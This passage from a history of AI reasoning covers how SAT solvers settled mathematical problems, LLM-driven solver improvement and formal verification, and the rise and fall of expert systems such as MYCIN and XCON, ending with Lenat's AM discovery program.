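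The choice of formulas may also have helped the newer team. The formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers have often used this set to tune their solvers, which was not possible for GRASP and zChaff. On the other hand, modern solvers are designed for modern machines, which may be why MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition, did worse than siege on the old machine.

The gains from the newer solvers and the newer computer also multiplied when combined. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 formulas, while new solvers on the new computer solved an average of 191, far more than either team solved in the challenge.

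The study included a cleaner comparison of DPLL and CDCL, using versions of both that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. On the 2019 computer, the DPLL program solved four formulas and the CDCL program solved 98. Simplifying the formulas beforehand raised these totals to 45 and 104.

### Why industrial formulas are easier than the worst case

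Industrial formulas are rarely among the hardest of their size. A formula for a circuit with 60 inputs and 100,000 gates has 100,060 variables, but once a solver has set the 60 input variables, unit propagation fills in the rest. So the solver has to try at most 2^60 combinations instead of 2^100,060.

That is still about 10^18 combinations, so a small number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. Many ciphers take short keys, so a formula for finding the key also has few inputs, yet solvers do badly on some cryptographic formulas. Cipher designers make every output depend on every part of the key. In an ordinary chip or program, most parts interact with only a few others, so a solver can often learn something about one part that remains useful whatever values it tries for the rest.

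Researchers usually call this "hidden structure", and they have tried to define it in two ways. Some measure properties of formulas that correlate with fast solving, such as how far the variables fall into clusters with few clauses between them. Fichte and colleagues point out that such a correlation doesn't guarantee that every formula with the property is easy. Other researchers prove that particular kinds of structure make a formula easy for an algorithm designed to exploit them, but these algorithms generally differ from CDCL, so the proofs don't explain why CDCL works.

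Theory therefore explains only part of why solvers are so fast. In a 2026 lecture, Fichte answered the question with "We don't fully know." A user with a new kind of formula usually has to run a solver to find out whether solving it will take seconds or centuries.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

SAT solvers have also settled questions in mathematics. One question was about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple.

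Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the positive integers can't be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²). Such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

Their encoding gives each number a variable, which is true if the number belongs to the first group and false if it belongs to the second. Each triple gets two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause "x3 or x4 or x5" ensures that at least one of the numbers is in the first group, and "not x3 or not x4 or not x5" ensures that at least one is in the second.

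There are about 10^2,355 ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups, so Heule and colleagues simplified the problem before running the solver. They first removed triples that could not affect the answer, such as those containing a number that appears in no other triple. This left 3,745 variables. They also put 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples, in the first group. This doesn't affect whether a solution exists, because swapping the two groups in any solution gives another solution.

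They then used *cube-and-conquer*. One solver, which estimates well how a decision will affect the whole formula, split the problem into a million cases and then split those into billions of smaller ones. A CDCL solver handled the small cases, which had short refutations. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, equivalent to more than four years on a single core.

Anyone can check the solution for 7,824 in a second, but for 7,825 the solver reported that no solution exists. Solvers can now output a record of the clauses they learn, which a separate program can check. The record for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes, but others can reconstruct it from a compressed version of 68 gigabytes.

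*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker that had itself been proved correct, and its use on a newly generated version of the proof. Solving took 508 processor-days and the final check took 2,608, about five times as much computing. The result still depends on the clauses being a correct translation of the original question.

In 2017 Marijn Heule used similar methods to find the fifth Schur number, a problem about a century old. The answer is 160, the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be split into five groups so that no group contains two numbers and their sum (counting a number plus itself). The proof takes up two petabytes, ten times as much as the one for Pythagorean triples.

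These are real theorems, but their proofs give mathematicians little insight into why they are true. Heule and colleagues described a solver's proof as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". People made the important choices about encoding, symmetry and how to split the problem.

### The chessboard that defeats clause learning

The chessboard with two opposite corners missing shows a limit of CDCL. A SAT encoding of the puzzle has a variable for each place a domino could go. One clause for each square requires some domino to cover it, and other clauses prevent two dominoes from covering the same square. The formula for the 8-by-8 board has 108 variables and 344 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards.

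But every clause that a basic CDCL solver learns follows from earlier clauses by resolution, so Alekhnovich's exponential lower bound applies to the solver too. The solver still cannot find the one-line argument from colour.

A solver can get around the limit by doing arithmetic. Each possible domino gets the value 1 if it is used and 0 if it isn't, so the values of the dominoes that could cover a given square must add up to 1. If the missing corners are white, adding these equations for the 32 black squares gives a total of 32 dominoes, but adding them for the 30 white squares gives 30. Linear algebra can find this contradiction without being given the squares' colours. Some solvers include arithmetic rules of this kind, known as *cutting planes*, but they need the problem written as equations or must recover the equations from the clauses.

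Another approach lets a solver rule out some solutions as long as it can't rule out all of them. Two horizontal dominoes, one above the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. Any covering that uses the horizontal pair can be changed to use the vertical pair instead, so the solver can forbid the horizontal pair. Resolution can't justify this step, because the clause that forbids the pair doesn't follow from the existing clauses. In 2019 Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere used rules of this type to produce short proofs for large boards, and a program then checked the proofs.

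A solver can also define new variables, such as one that is true exactly when both a and b are true. This addition, called *extended resolution*, makes short proofs possible for the chessboard. Heule and colleagues note that the standard format for solvers' proofs is essentially as powerful as extended resolution. But a format that allows a short proof doesn't help a solver find one, because there are endless possible definitions and most are useless.

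The later solvers can handle the puzzle, but only because researchers who already knew the puzzle gave them suitable rules. People still had to find a good representation, which was the step Newell and Simon considered hard.

### Planning as satisfiability

Planning was one of the first AI tasks that researchers translated into SAT. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed the idea in *Planning as Satisfiability* (1992) and developed it in *Pushing the Envelope* (1996). They wrote down the conditions that a valid plan of a fixed length must satisfy and used a solver to find a plan that met them, whereas Green had used QA3 to prove that a plan exists.

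Each fact and each action gets a separate variable for every time step. For example, one variable represents moving block A from block C to block B at step 1. If that move happens, one clause requires A to be on C at step 1, and another requires A to be on B at step 2. More clauses describe the starting position and the goal. Others allow a fact to change only if some action changes it, so that everything else stays the same. For a door, one such clause would be "not open at step 1, or open at step 2, or someone closes it at step 1".

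If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, the action variables that are true make up the plan. If it proves that none exists, the program adds a time step and tries again. When the program starts with one time step and rules out each length before trying the next, the first plan it finds takes the fewest possible time steps.

In the 1996 paper, Kautz and Selman often used a local search solver, which starts with a random assignment and repeatedly changes a variable in a false clause. Such a solver can find plans quickly but can't prove that no plan exists. With suitable encodings, Kautz and Selman solved hard planning problems many times faster than the best specialised planners of the day. According to Le Berre, huge formulas from planning and model checking in turn prompted the design of the new solvers.

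This result was striking because a general solver with no built-in knowledge of planning beat programs written for planning. But Kautz and Selman presented the method as a better way to plan, and did not promise general intelligence in either paper.

### Did anyone expect general intelligence from SAT solving?

The larger claims for SAT solvers are about how many tasks they can help with. In endorsements written for a handbook on SAT and collected in Biere's talk, Knuth called SAT a "killer app" because solving so many other problems depends on it, and Edmund Clarke, a pioneer of model checking, called SAT solving a key technology for computer science in this century. Neither suggested that a solver would become a general intelligence.

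Fichte and colleagues come closest to linking SAT solvers with the ambitions of early AI. After discussing the proof about Pythagorean triples, they write that progress in SAT solving finally fulfils "some of the early promises" that researchers made about automated reasoning in the 1960s. That is a fair description of machines proving theorems, but it does not cover McCarthy's advice taker, which was supposed to choose the relevant facts for itself.

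SAT solvers are general because a very wide range of problems can be translated for them. *Satisfiability modulo theories*, or SMT, extended that range by adding subjects such as arithmetic. Suppose a formula requires "x is less than 3, or y" and also "x is greater than 5". The SAT part treats the two comparisons as plain true-or-false variables and may make both true. An arithmetic module then detects that they can't both hold, and the solver learns a clause that rules out the combination. SMT solvers are now standard tools for checking software.

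People still have to translate the problem for the solver, much as they did for GPS. They decide which facts matter and express them as clauses. A poor encoding can make an easy problem intractable, and Fichte and colleagues warn that encoding often takes detailed knowledge of the subject and skill with solvers.

A CDCL solver learns only in a narrow sense, by deriving consequences of the formula it already has, such as that a particular variable must be false. It can't detect that the person who wrote the formula left out a relevant option, such as taking a taxi. The clauses it learns from one formula are generally of no use on an unrelated one, so solving a million problems usually doesn't make it any better at solving the next.

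### Solvers and proofs written by language models

LLMs can now improve SAT solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) introduced SATLUTION, a system in which LLM agents repeatedly plan and write changes to a complete solver. The agents started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT competition. After each round, the system checked that the new versions gave correct answers and measured their speed on that competition's formulas. Over dozens of rounds, the agents produced solvers that outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition.

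The agents had not seen the 2025 results as feedback, so they did more than tune their solvers to a known test. But they started from decades of human work, and the SAT solvers that the LLM engineered still used conventional search to solve the formulas.

LLMs have also taken on work in software verification, where SAT and SMT solvers have long been important. In Dafny, a programming language for verified software, a programmer writes the code and states what it should do, and an SMT solver tries to prove that it does. When the solver can't find a proof, the programmer has traditionally had to add hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that uses an LLM to write these hints, though the solver still does much of the proving.

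Anthropic and the verification company Theorem shifted far more of the work to an LLM in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. Claude's proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, far too many to test.

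Published accounts credit Claude, not a SAT solver, with building the main proofs, though SAT-based tools may have helped with individual steps. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, from the Russian-language technology site OpenNET (2026), reports that Claude wrote them for Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step against fixed logical rules. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that the proofs concern the libraries' compiled code. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof.

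A smaller part of the project did use SAT technology. According to OpenNET, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and verified it with a tool called Verus. Verus passes its proof obligations to an SMT solver, which has a SAT solver at its core.

Google DeepMind made a similar choice in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and the system accepted a proof only if the proof assistant Lean had checked it.

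Proof assistants suit LLMs because they accept arguments that can't be written as plain clauses. For example, a proof about every pass through a loop can use mathematical induction, and a proof about the chessboard can count colours. Such proofs used to take a lot of work because a person had to find each argument. LLMs can now suggest the arguments, and the proof assistant catches their mistakes.

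These guarantees, like those for A*, have limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 particular ways of running the libraries, within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They don't cover faulty hardware or errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once, and they don't show that a library does everything its users want. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs, because a proof establishes only what somebody thought to specify.

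## What did expert systems achieve, and why did they stay narrow?

Expert systems used simple methods of inference, and their builders spent most of their effort collecting what specialists knew about one narrow task. SAT solvers, by contrast, combine a powerful general method with almost no knowledge of the subject. Companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems during the 1980s, and some supporters hoped the approach would also lead to more general machines.

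### DENDRAL and the knowledge principle

Work on DENDRAL, usually considered the first expert system, began at Stanford in 1965. Its builders included Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist. They wanted a program that could work out how the atoms in an unknown compound are connected. Chemists investigate this with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures the fragments' masses. DENDRAL took the compound's formula and these masses, and proposed structures that could have produced them.

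The formula alone leaves a very large search space. The atoms in C20H43N, for example, can be connected in 14,715,813 ways, even ignoring differences in spatial arrangement. DENDRAL's generator could list every possible structure without repeats, and DENDRAL used rules from chemistry to avoid generating most of them.

One rule detects ketones, in which a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom (the CO group) sits between two carbon chains. A ketone tends to break on one side of this group or the other, so the spectrum should show two kinds of fragment, each made of one chain plus the CO group. Because both fragments include the CO group, their masses add up to the molecule's mass plus 28, the mass of that group.

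Suppose the formula is C8H16O, which has a mass of 128, and the spectrum has strong peaks at 57 and 99. These add up to 156, or 128 + 28, as the rule requires. Subtracting 28 from each peak leaves 29 and 71, the masses of chains with two and five carbon atoms. There are 33 ketones with this formula, but only eight have chains of those lengths, so the generator can skip the rest. DENDRAL then predicts the spectrum of each remaining candidate and ranks them by how well the predictions match the data.

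Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg drew a general lesson from this work in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, a 1968 talk printed in 1971. They distinguished a program's generality, the range of problems it can attempt, from its expertness, the quality of its answers and the resources needed to produce them. They observed that generality seldom goes with superior performance, and wrote that "the experts usually are specialists". Feigenbaum says in a note in Stanford's catalogue that this paper was where they first published the claim that "knowledge is power". This generalisation became known as the *knowledge principle*, which holds that a program's competence comes mainly from its domain knowledge and only secondarily from its reasoning method.

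DENDRAL's builders had not given up on generality. *On Generality and Problem Solving* ends with a design for a general problem solver based on the "big switch" theory, in which a general system is made up of many specialised programs and a mechanism for choosing among them. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recall in *DENDRAL*, their retrospective on the project, that they also hoped to automate the collection of knowledge. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, used the spectra of known compounds to derive new rules about how molecules break up. But its programmers had chosen the form of the rules, and they were working in a subject where they already had a good theory of what to look for.

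### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford developed MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating serious infections. Laboratories often need a day or more to identify the organism responsible, so a physician may have to choose antibiotics before knowing what it is.

MYCIN had several hundred rules. In plain English, one reads roughly: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the digestive tract, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

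MYCIN used *backward chaining*, which starts from a hypothesis and works back to the evidence. To decide whether the organism was *Bacteroides*, it found the rules that could establish this and checked their conditions. Some conditions were the conclusions of other rules, so it checked the conditions of those rules too. It prompted the physician for any fact that no rule could supply, such as where a sample came from. The physician could ask why the question mattered, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

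The 0.7 in the rule is a *certainty factor*, the specialists' estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If the physician is sure of the first two conditions but the third has a certainty of only 0.8, MYCIN takes the lowest of the three and multiplies it by 0.7, which gives 0.56. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties a and b, it combines them as follows:

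combined certainty = a + b × (1 − a)

For certainties of 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule removes half the doubt left by the first. The order of the rules does not affect the result, and supporting evidence can never push the total above 1.

The formula works badly when two rules rely on the same evidence. If each gives 0.6 because of a single laboratory result, MYCIN counts the result twice and arrives at 0.84. Its builders had to group related findings into one rule to avoid this.

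Evidence against a conclusion caused a different problem. The original version of MYCIN added up the evidence for and against separately, then subtracted. Many supporting rules might produce a total of 0.999, but one opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored any result at or below 0.2, so one opposing rule could cancel all the supporting ones. The developers later adopted a formula that gives 0.995 for the same evidence.

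### MYCIN against the physicians

Despite these flaws, MYCIN gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods and its knowledge of meningitis chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment for every case, based on the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

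Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer program. They rated a prescription acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases that missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
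| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN finished only two ratings ahead of the best of them, and ten cases is a small sample, so the results show that it was comparable to the specialists but don't establish that it was better. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the physicians who treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

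The scores were low partly because the judges disagreed with one another. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin, but the other four judges wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Physicians never adopted MYCIN for routine care. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. It was also inconvenient to use, because it ran on a large shared computer with no connection to hospital records, and a physician could spend half an hour typing in answers. This difficulty did not arise in the evaluation because the prescribing physicians worked from prepared summaries and did not have to operate the program.

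MYCIN's design had more influence than its medical advice. Its developers removed the medical rules and kept the rest as EMYCIN, an expert system "shell" that could work with rules about other subjects. PUFF, one of the programs built with EMYCIN, interpreted lung function tests. Replacing the rules was enough to make the same inference method competent in a new subject, as one would expect from the knowledge principle.

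### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial expert system configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Before DEC could build one, somebody had to check that the order was complete and decide where each part would go. Several attempts to automate this with conventional programs had failed.

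John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon wrote a rule-based program for the task, first called R1 and later XCON. One rule concerns a module that connects terminals to the computer. If the program has chosen such a module to install, has found a suitable place with enough free slots and has not yet assigned the module panel space, the program checks whether panel space is available.

McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) estimates that a typical configuration takes about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to proceed at each. A blind search would have 3^1,000 possible sequences to consider, or about 10^477. McDermott had expected the program to use generate-and-test, but with enough knowledge it could install the components in an order that never required it to undo a step. The rules had in effect reduced the branching factor to one for most of the task, though the program still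 searched when arranging the cabinets in a customer's room.

The number of rules grew quickly. The figures below up to 1980 come from McDermott. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee, gives the next, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last.

| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 (prototype) | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
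| June 1980 (after a rewrite) | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of these concerned details that human configurers didn't normally work out. But in regular use between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, though roughly a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings. McDermott concluded that the program had still been "a very inexperienced configurer" because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

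XCON eventually became part of DEC's normal manufacturing process. By 1986 DEC estimated that XCON was saving it about $40 million a year. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the company's figure of more than $40 million covered both XCON and a related system. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives only $25 million for XCON. All of these figures appear to come from DEC, which had an interest in promoting its success.

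Keeping the program up to date was expensive because DEC kept introducing new products. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, which works out to about 12 every working day. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each had cost $200,000 a year, the total would have been about $12 million a year, so XCON could still have been a bargain. A smaller company would have had to do the same kind of maintenance for much less gain.

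### Getting knowledge out of experts

People who built expert systems called themselves *knowledge engineers*. They interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran the program on test cases and asked the specialist to explain what had gone wrong. This was slow because specialists couldn't simply list what they knew. McDermott found that DEC's experts recalled much of their knowledge only when they saw the program make a mistake. The experts insisted that they had told him everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote fixed procedures for those parts, but the experts were wrong. The prototype could configure simple orders, but handling special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task.

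The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed knowledge engineers in AI laboratories from 1986 and published an analysis, "Engineering Knowledge", in 1993. The engineers tended to talk about knowledge as a substance they could extract from an expert's head. They relied on interviews, often with a single expert, and seldom watched experts doing their jobs. Forsythe argued that this approach leaves out knowledge that people use but can't state, and knowledge spread across a group of colleagues.

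An episode at DEC fits this criticism. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that the program added missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, because this was one of the main reasons for building it. But about a fifth of the orders the factory received were incomplete, and the staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. A plan that included parts nobody had ordered was useless to them. The experts' rules about computers were correct, but they didn't cover how the factory worked.

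Forsythe's study describes the practices of particular laboratories and can't show how many failures those practices caused. A more radical objection is that most knowledge depends on context, so rules written in advance matter less than what people work out while dealing with the problem at hand. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (1996) considers this view and calls for an experiment to find out how well various tools would work if it were true. XCON is evidence against the strongest version of the view, since its prewritten rules configured almost all of DEC's computers, although DEC had to keep revising the rules.

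### Interacting rules and the lack of learning

In principle, rules are easy to add because each one states when it applies. Early experience with XCON supported this. When McDermott's group extended the program to handle customers' special requirements, they added about 100 rules and changed almost none of the existing ones.

But two rules can affect each other even when neither mentions the other. If several rules apply at once, XCON's programming language generally selects the most specific. A new rule for a special case can therefore take precedence over an older one in situations that the new rule's author never considered. A set of 6,200 rules contains more than 19 million pairs. Most pairs never interact, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. Soloway and colleagues found that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language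 to make maintenance easier.

The programs also didn't learn from use. XCON could process thousands of orders without improving unless a person changed its rules. McDermott attributed part of the difficulty to "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) points out that MYCIN needed regular updates as medical journals reported new uses and side effects of drugs. Meta-DENDRAL could learn rules in one well-understood area of chemistry, but most expert systems had no similar ability.

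Expanding expert systems into new subjects was expensive because each subject needed its own experts, interviews and test cases, even when a shell such as EMYCIN provided a ready-made inference method. Ten narrow systems cost roughly ten times as much as one, and combining them would not have produced a program that could handle an eleventh subject.

### Brittleness

Expert systems often failed suddenly on cases their builders had not foreseen, a weakness called *brittleness*. They had only their rules to work from, whereas a human specialist who meets an unfamiliar case can usually tell that something is odd, then fall back on general knowledge or ask a colleague.

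John McCarthy gave an example of MYCIN's narrowness in 1984. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of cholera long before the treatment ended. A physician would know to treat the dehydration. MYCIN had no rules about how cholera kills people, and nothing to indicate that they were missing.

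Certainty factors don't solve this problem because they measure how strongly the rules support each conclusion, on the assumption that the rules cover the case. If the correct answer isn't among the possible conclusions, a wrong one can still receive a high score. The evaluation by Yu and colleagues couldn't reveal this weakness because every patient had meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered. MYCIN's high score is therefore good evidence of skill only within that area.

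Adding a warning for each kind of case an expert system isn't suited to helps only with cases that somebody has thought of. One ambitious response was Cyc, a project that set out to write down enough everyday knowledge for programs to fall back on.

### The boom and Japan's Fifth Generation

XCON's savings helped persuade investors that expert systems had a commercial future. Start-ups sold shells and consulting, and two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, and McDermott founded one. Peter Hart, who co-invented A*, started another and later recalled that new companies seemed to appear every week.

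Governments joined in after Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Japanese researchers planned a ten-year effort to build highly parallel computers for logical inference, and to use them for expert systems and for communicating with people in ordinary language. According to Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, presenting the project as a threat to the US computer industry and calling for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

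In 1983 the US military research agency DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. American companies pooled research in a consortium called MCC. Britain started the Alvey programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT.

The commercial promise of expert systems was that a program could do one specialist's task about as well as the specialist. Feigenbaum said a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough for this. MYCIN provides some support for that claim, but XCON needed thousands of rules. In their accounts of XCON, neither McDermott nor Polit predicted that it would grow into a general intelligence, and Polit advised companies to "avoid inflated expectations about the capabilities of artificial intelligence".

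The hope for general intelligence came from the knowledge principle, the idea that competence comes mainly from knowledge. If that were true, a program with enough knowledge about enough subjects might be competent at almost anything. The success of MYCIN and XCON did not establish this, because each worked in a domain that people had carefully defined beforehand.

### The warnings of 1984

Some AI researchers saw that customers were confusing the two promises. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the subject at its 1984 conference, and a transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, is not the McDermott who wrote XCON.

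Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" among experienced researchers, who worried that high expectations would "eventually result in disaster". In his worst case, within five years the military's autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would abandon the Fifth Generation, every start-up would collapse and funding for AI would disappear. He said some people called this an "AI Winter". He didn't think it was likely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public so that it wouldn't happen.

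Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert system companies. The developer believed these programs could already hold everything a person knows. When Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer answered, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

Schank was more worried about large companies than about the press. Many were setting up AI groups whose members had little training beyond reading a book. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose executives would then complain to senior defence officials. He also warned that commercial work was drawing people away from basic research, although "we are nowhere near the solution". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the belief that existing designs only needed to get bigger, which he summed up as "Let's run 30,000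 rules. Let's run 50,000 frames." (A frame is a structured description of a type of object or event.)

John McDermott, who wrote XCON, disagreed that disappointment would lead people to withdraw support. He thought customers would be satisfied with useful programs even if they had hoped for more, and would adjust their expectations when a program made mistakes. In his experience, potential users were often more cautious than he was. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures but thought that a few important successes would keep government money coming.

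### The bust

The pessimists' predictions proved more accurate. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its main autonomous vehicle project, though research it had funded at Carnegie-Mellon contributed to later self-driving cars. Budget cuts reduced the wider programme. The market for Lisp workstations collapsed at about the same time because cheaper general-purpose computers had become fast enough to run the same software. Japan's project produced working parallel machines by the early 1990s, but they had few practical uses, and ordinary processors had improved so much that special hardware offered little advantage.

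Companies that had bought expert system software to depend less on scarce experts found that they had to hire a different kind of expert to maintain the rules, a problem much like the one Schank had described. DEC had responded by training its own staff with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, which few other companies could justify.

An article in Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as ambitious ideas, became impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. Databases became standard in almost every large organisation, while the expert system industry collapsed. Because the two technologies had such similar beginnings, excessive publicity can't be the whole explanation for the collapse. A company could fill a database with records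 it already kept, but an expert system needed knowledge that nobody had written down.

Rule-based programs remain useful where the rules are explicit and somebody has a reason to keep them current. Businesses use them to check insurance claims and loan applications, and hospitals use them to warn about dangerous combinations of drugs. Some business software still matches rules to data with descendants of Rete, an algorithm Charles Forgy developed for the family of languages McDermott used to write XCON.

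## Could discovery programs or hand-written common sense lead to general intelligence?

Expert systems didn't learn, and they failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent nearly fifty years on these two problems. He first wrote AM and EURISKO, programs that searched for new ideas. When they stalled, he concluded that they contained too little knowledge about the world and turned to Cyc, a hand-written store of common sense.

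### From sets to prime numbers

AM was Lenat's doctoral project. Lenat (1976) described mathematical research as a heuristic search in which the program generates concepts instead of moves or proofs. AM started with about 250 heuristics and 115 simple concepts, such as set union and equality, but no concept of number. Each concept had about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples and estimated worth, most of which were empty.

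AM kept a list of tasks, each with a priority and the reasons for doing it. It repeatedly took the highest-priority task and applied the relevant heuristics, which filled in slots, created concepts and suggested further tasks. AM worked on whatever its heuristics rated most interesting and had no goal test.

AM defined each concept by a short program, written in Lisp, that tested whether something was an example of it. It got from sets to prime numbers roughly as follows:

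1. AM looked for examples of equality and found very few, because most pairs of sets or lists are not equal. One heuristic suggested that a test that nearly everything fails may be less interesting than a weaker version of it. The Lisp test for equal lists compares the first elements, then does the same for the rest of each list. Without the comparison of elements, it only checks whether the lists have the same length.
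2. AM now had a strict relation, "equal", and a looser one, "same length". A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would turn the looser relation into the strict one. AM replaced every element with the symbol T, so any collection of three things became (T, T, T). Lenat named these collections "Numbers".
3. AM applied its existing operations to the new objects. Combining (T, T) with (T, T, T) gives five Ts, which is addition. Replacing each T in the first collection with a copy of the second gives six, which is multiplication. AM reached multiplication in four different ways, and this coincidence raised its worth.
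4. Another heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting function. The inverse of multiplication finds the numbers that multiply to give x, which are its factors.
5. A further heuristic recommended looking at the inputs that give extreme results. The numbers with the fewest factors are the primes.

AM then restricted addition to primes and looked for cases in which two primes add up to a third. One of the two must be 2, because two odd primes have an even sum, so the other prime and the sum differ by 2. This was an unusual route to the prime pairs, such as 11 and 13. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It couldn't prove anything, and Lenat acknowledged that it had found no mathematics new to the world purely on its own.

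Lenat had fairly modest hopes for AM, suggesting that programs like it might one day do the tedious legwork of research. Others were more excited. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

### Why AM ran dry

AM's results got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. It never mastered remainders or the idea of one number being greater than another, which limited its work in number theory. Lenat blamed its fixed set of heuristics. He described heuristics as compiled hindsight, and AM had none based on experience with the concepts it had just invented.

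Other researchers found it hard to tell what had produced the successes. Ritchie and Hanna argued in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. They saw this as a wider problem in AI, where researchers built large programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, leaving others little to build on. Lenat accepted the general complaint and explained that the code contained only about 150 separate rules because he had sometimes written several of the published heuristics as one large block.

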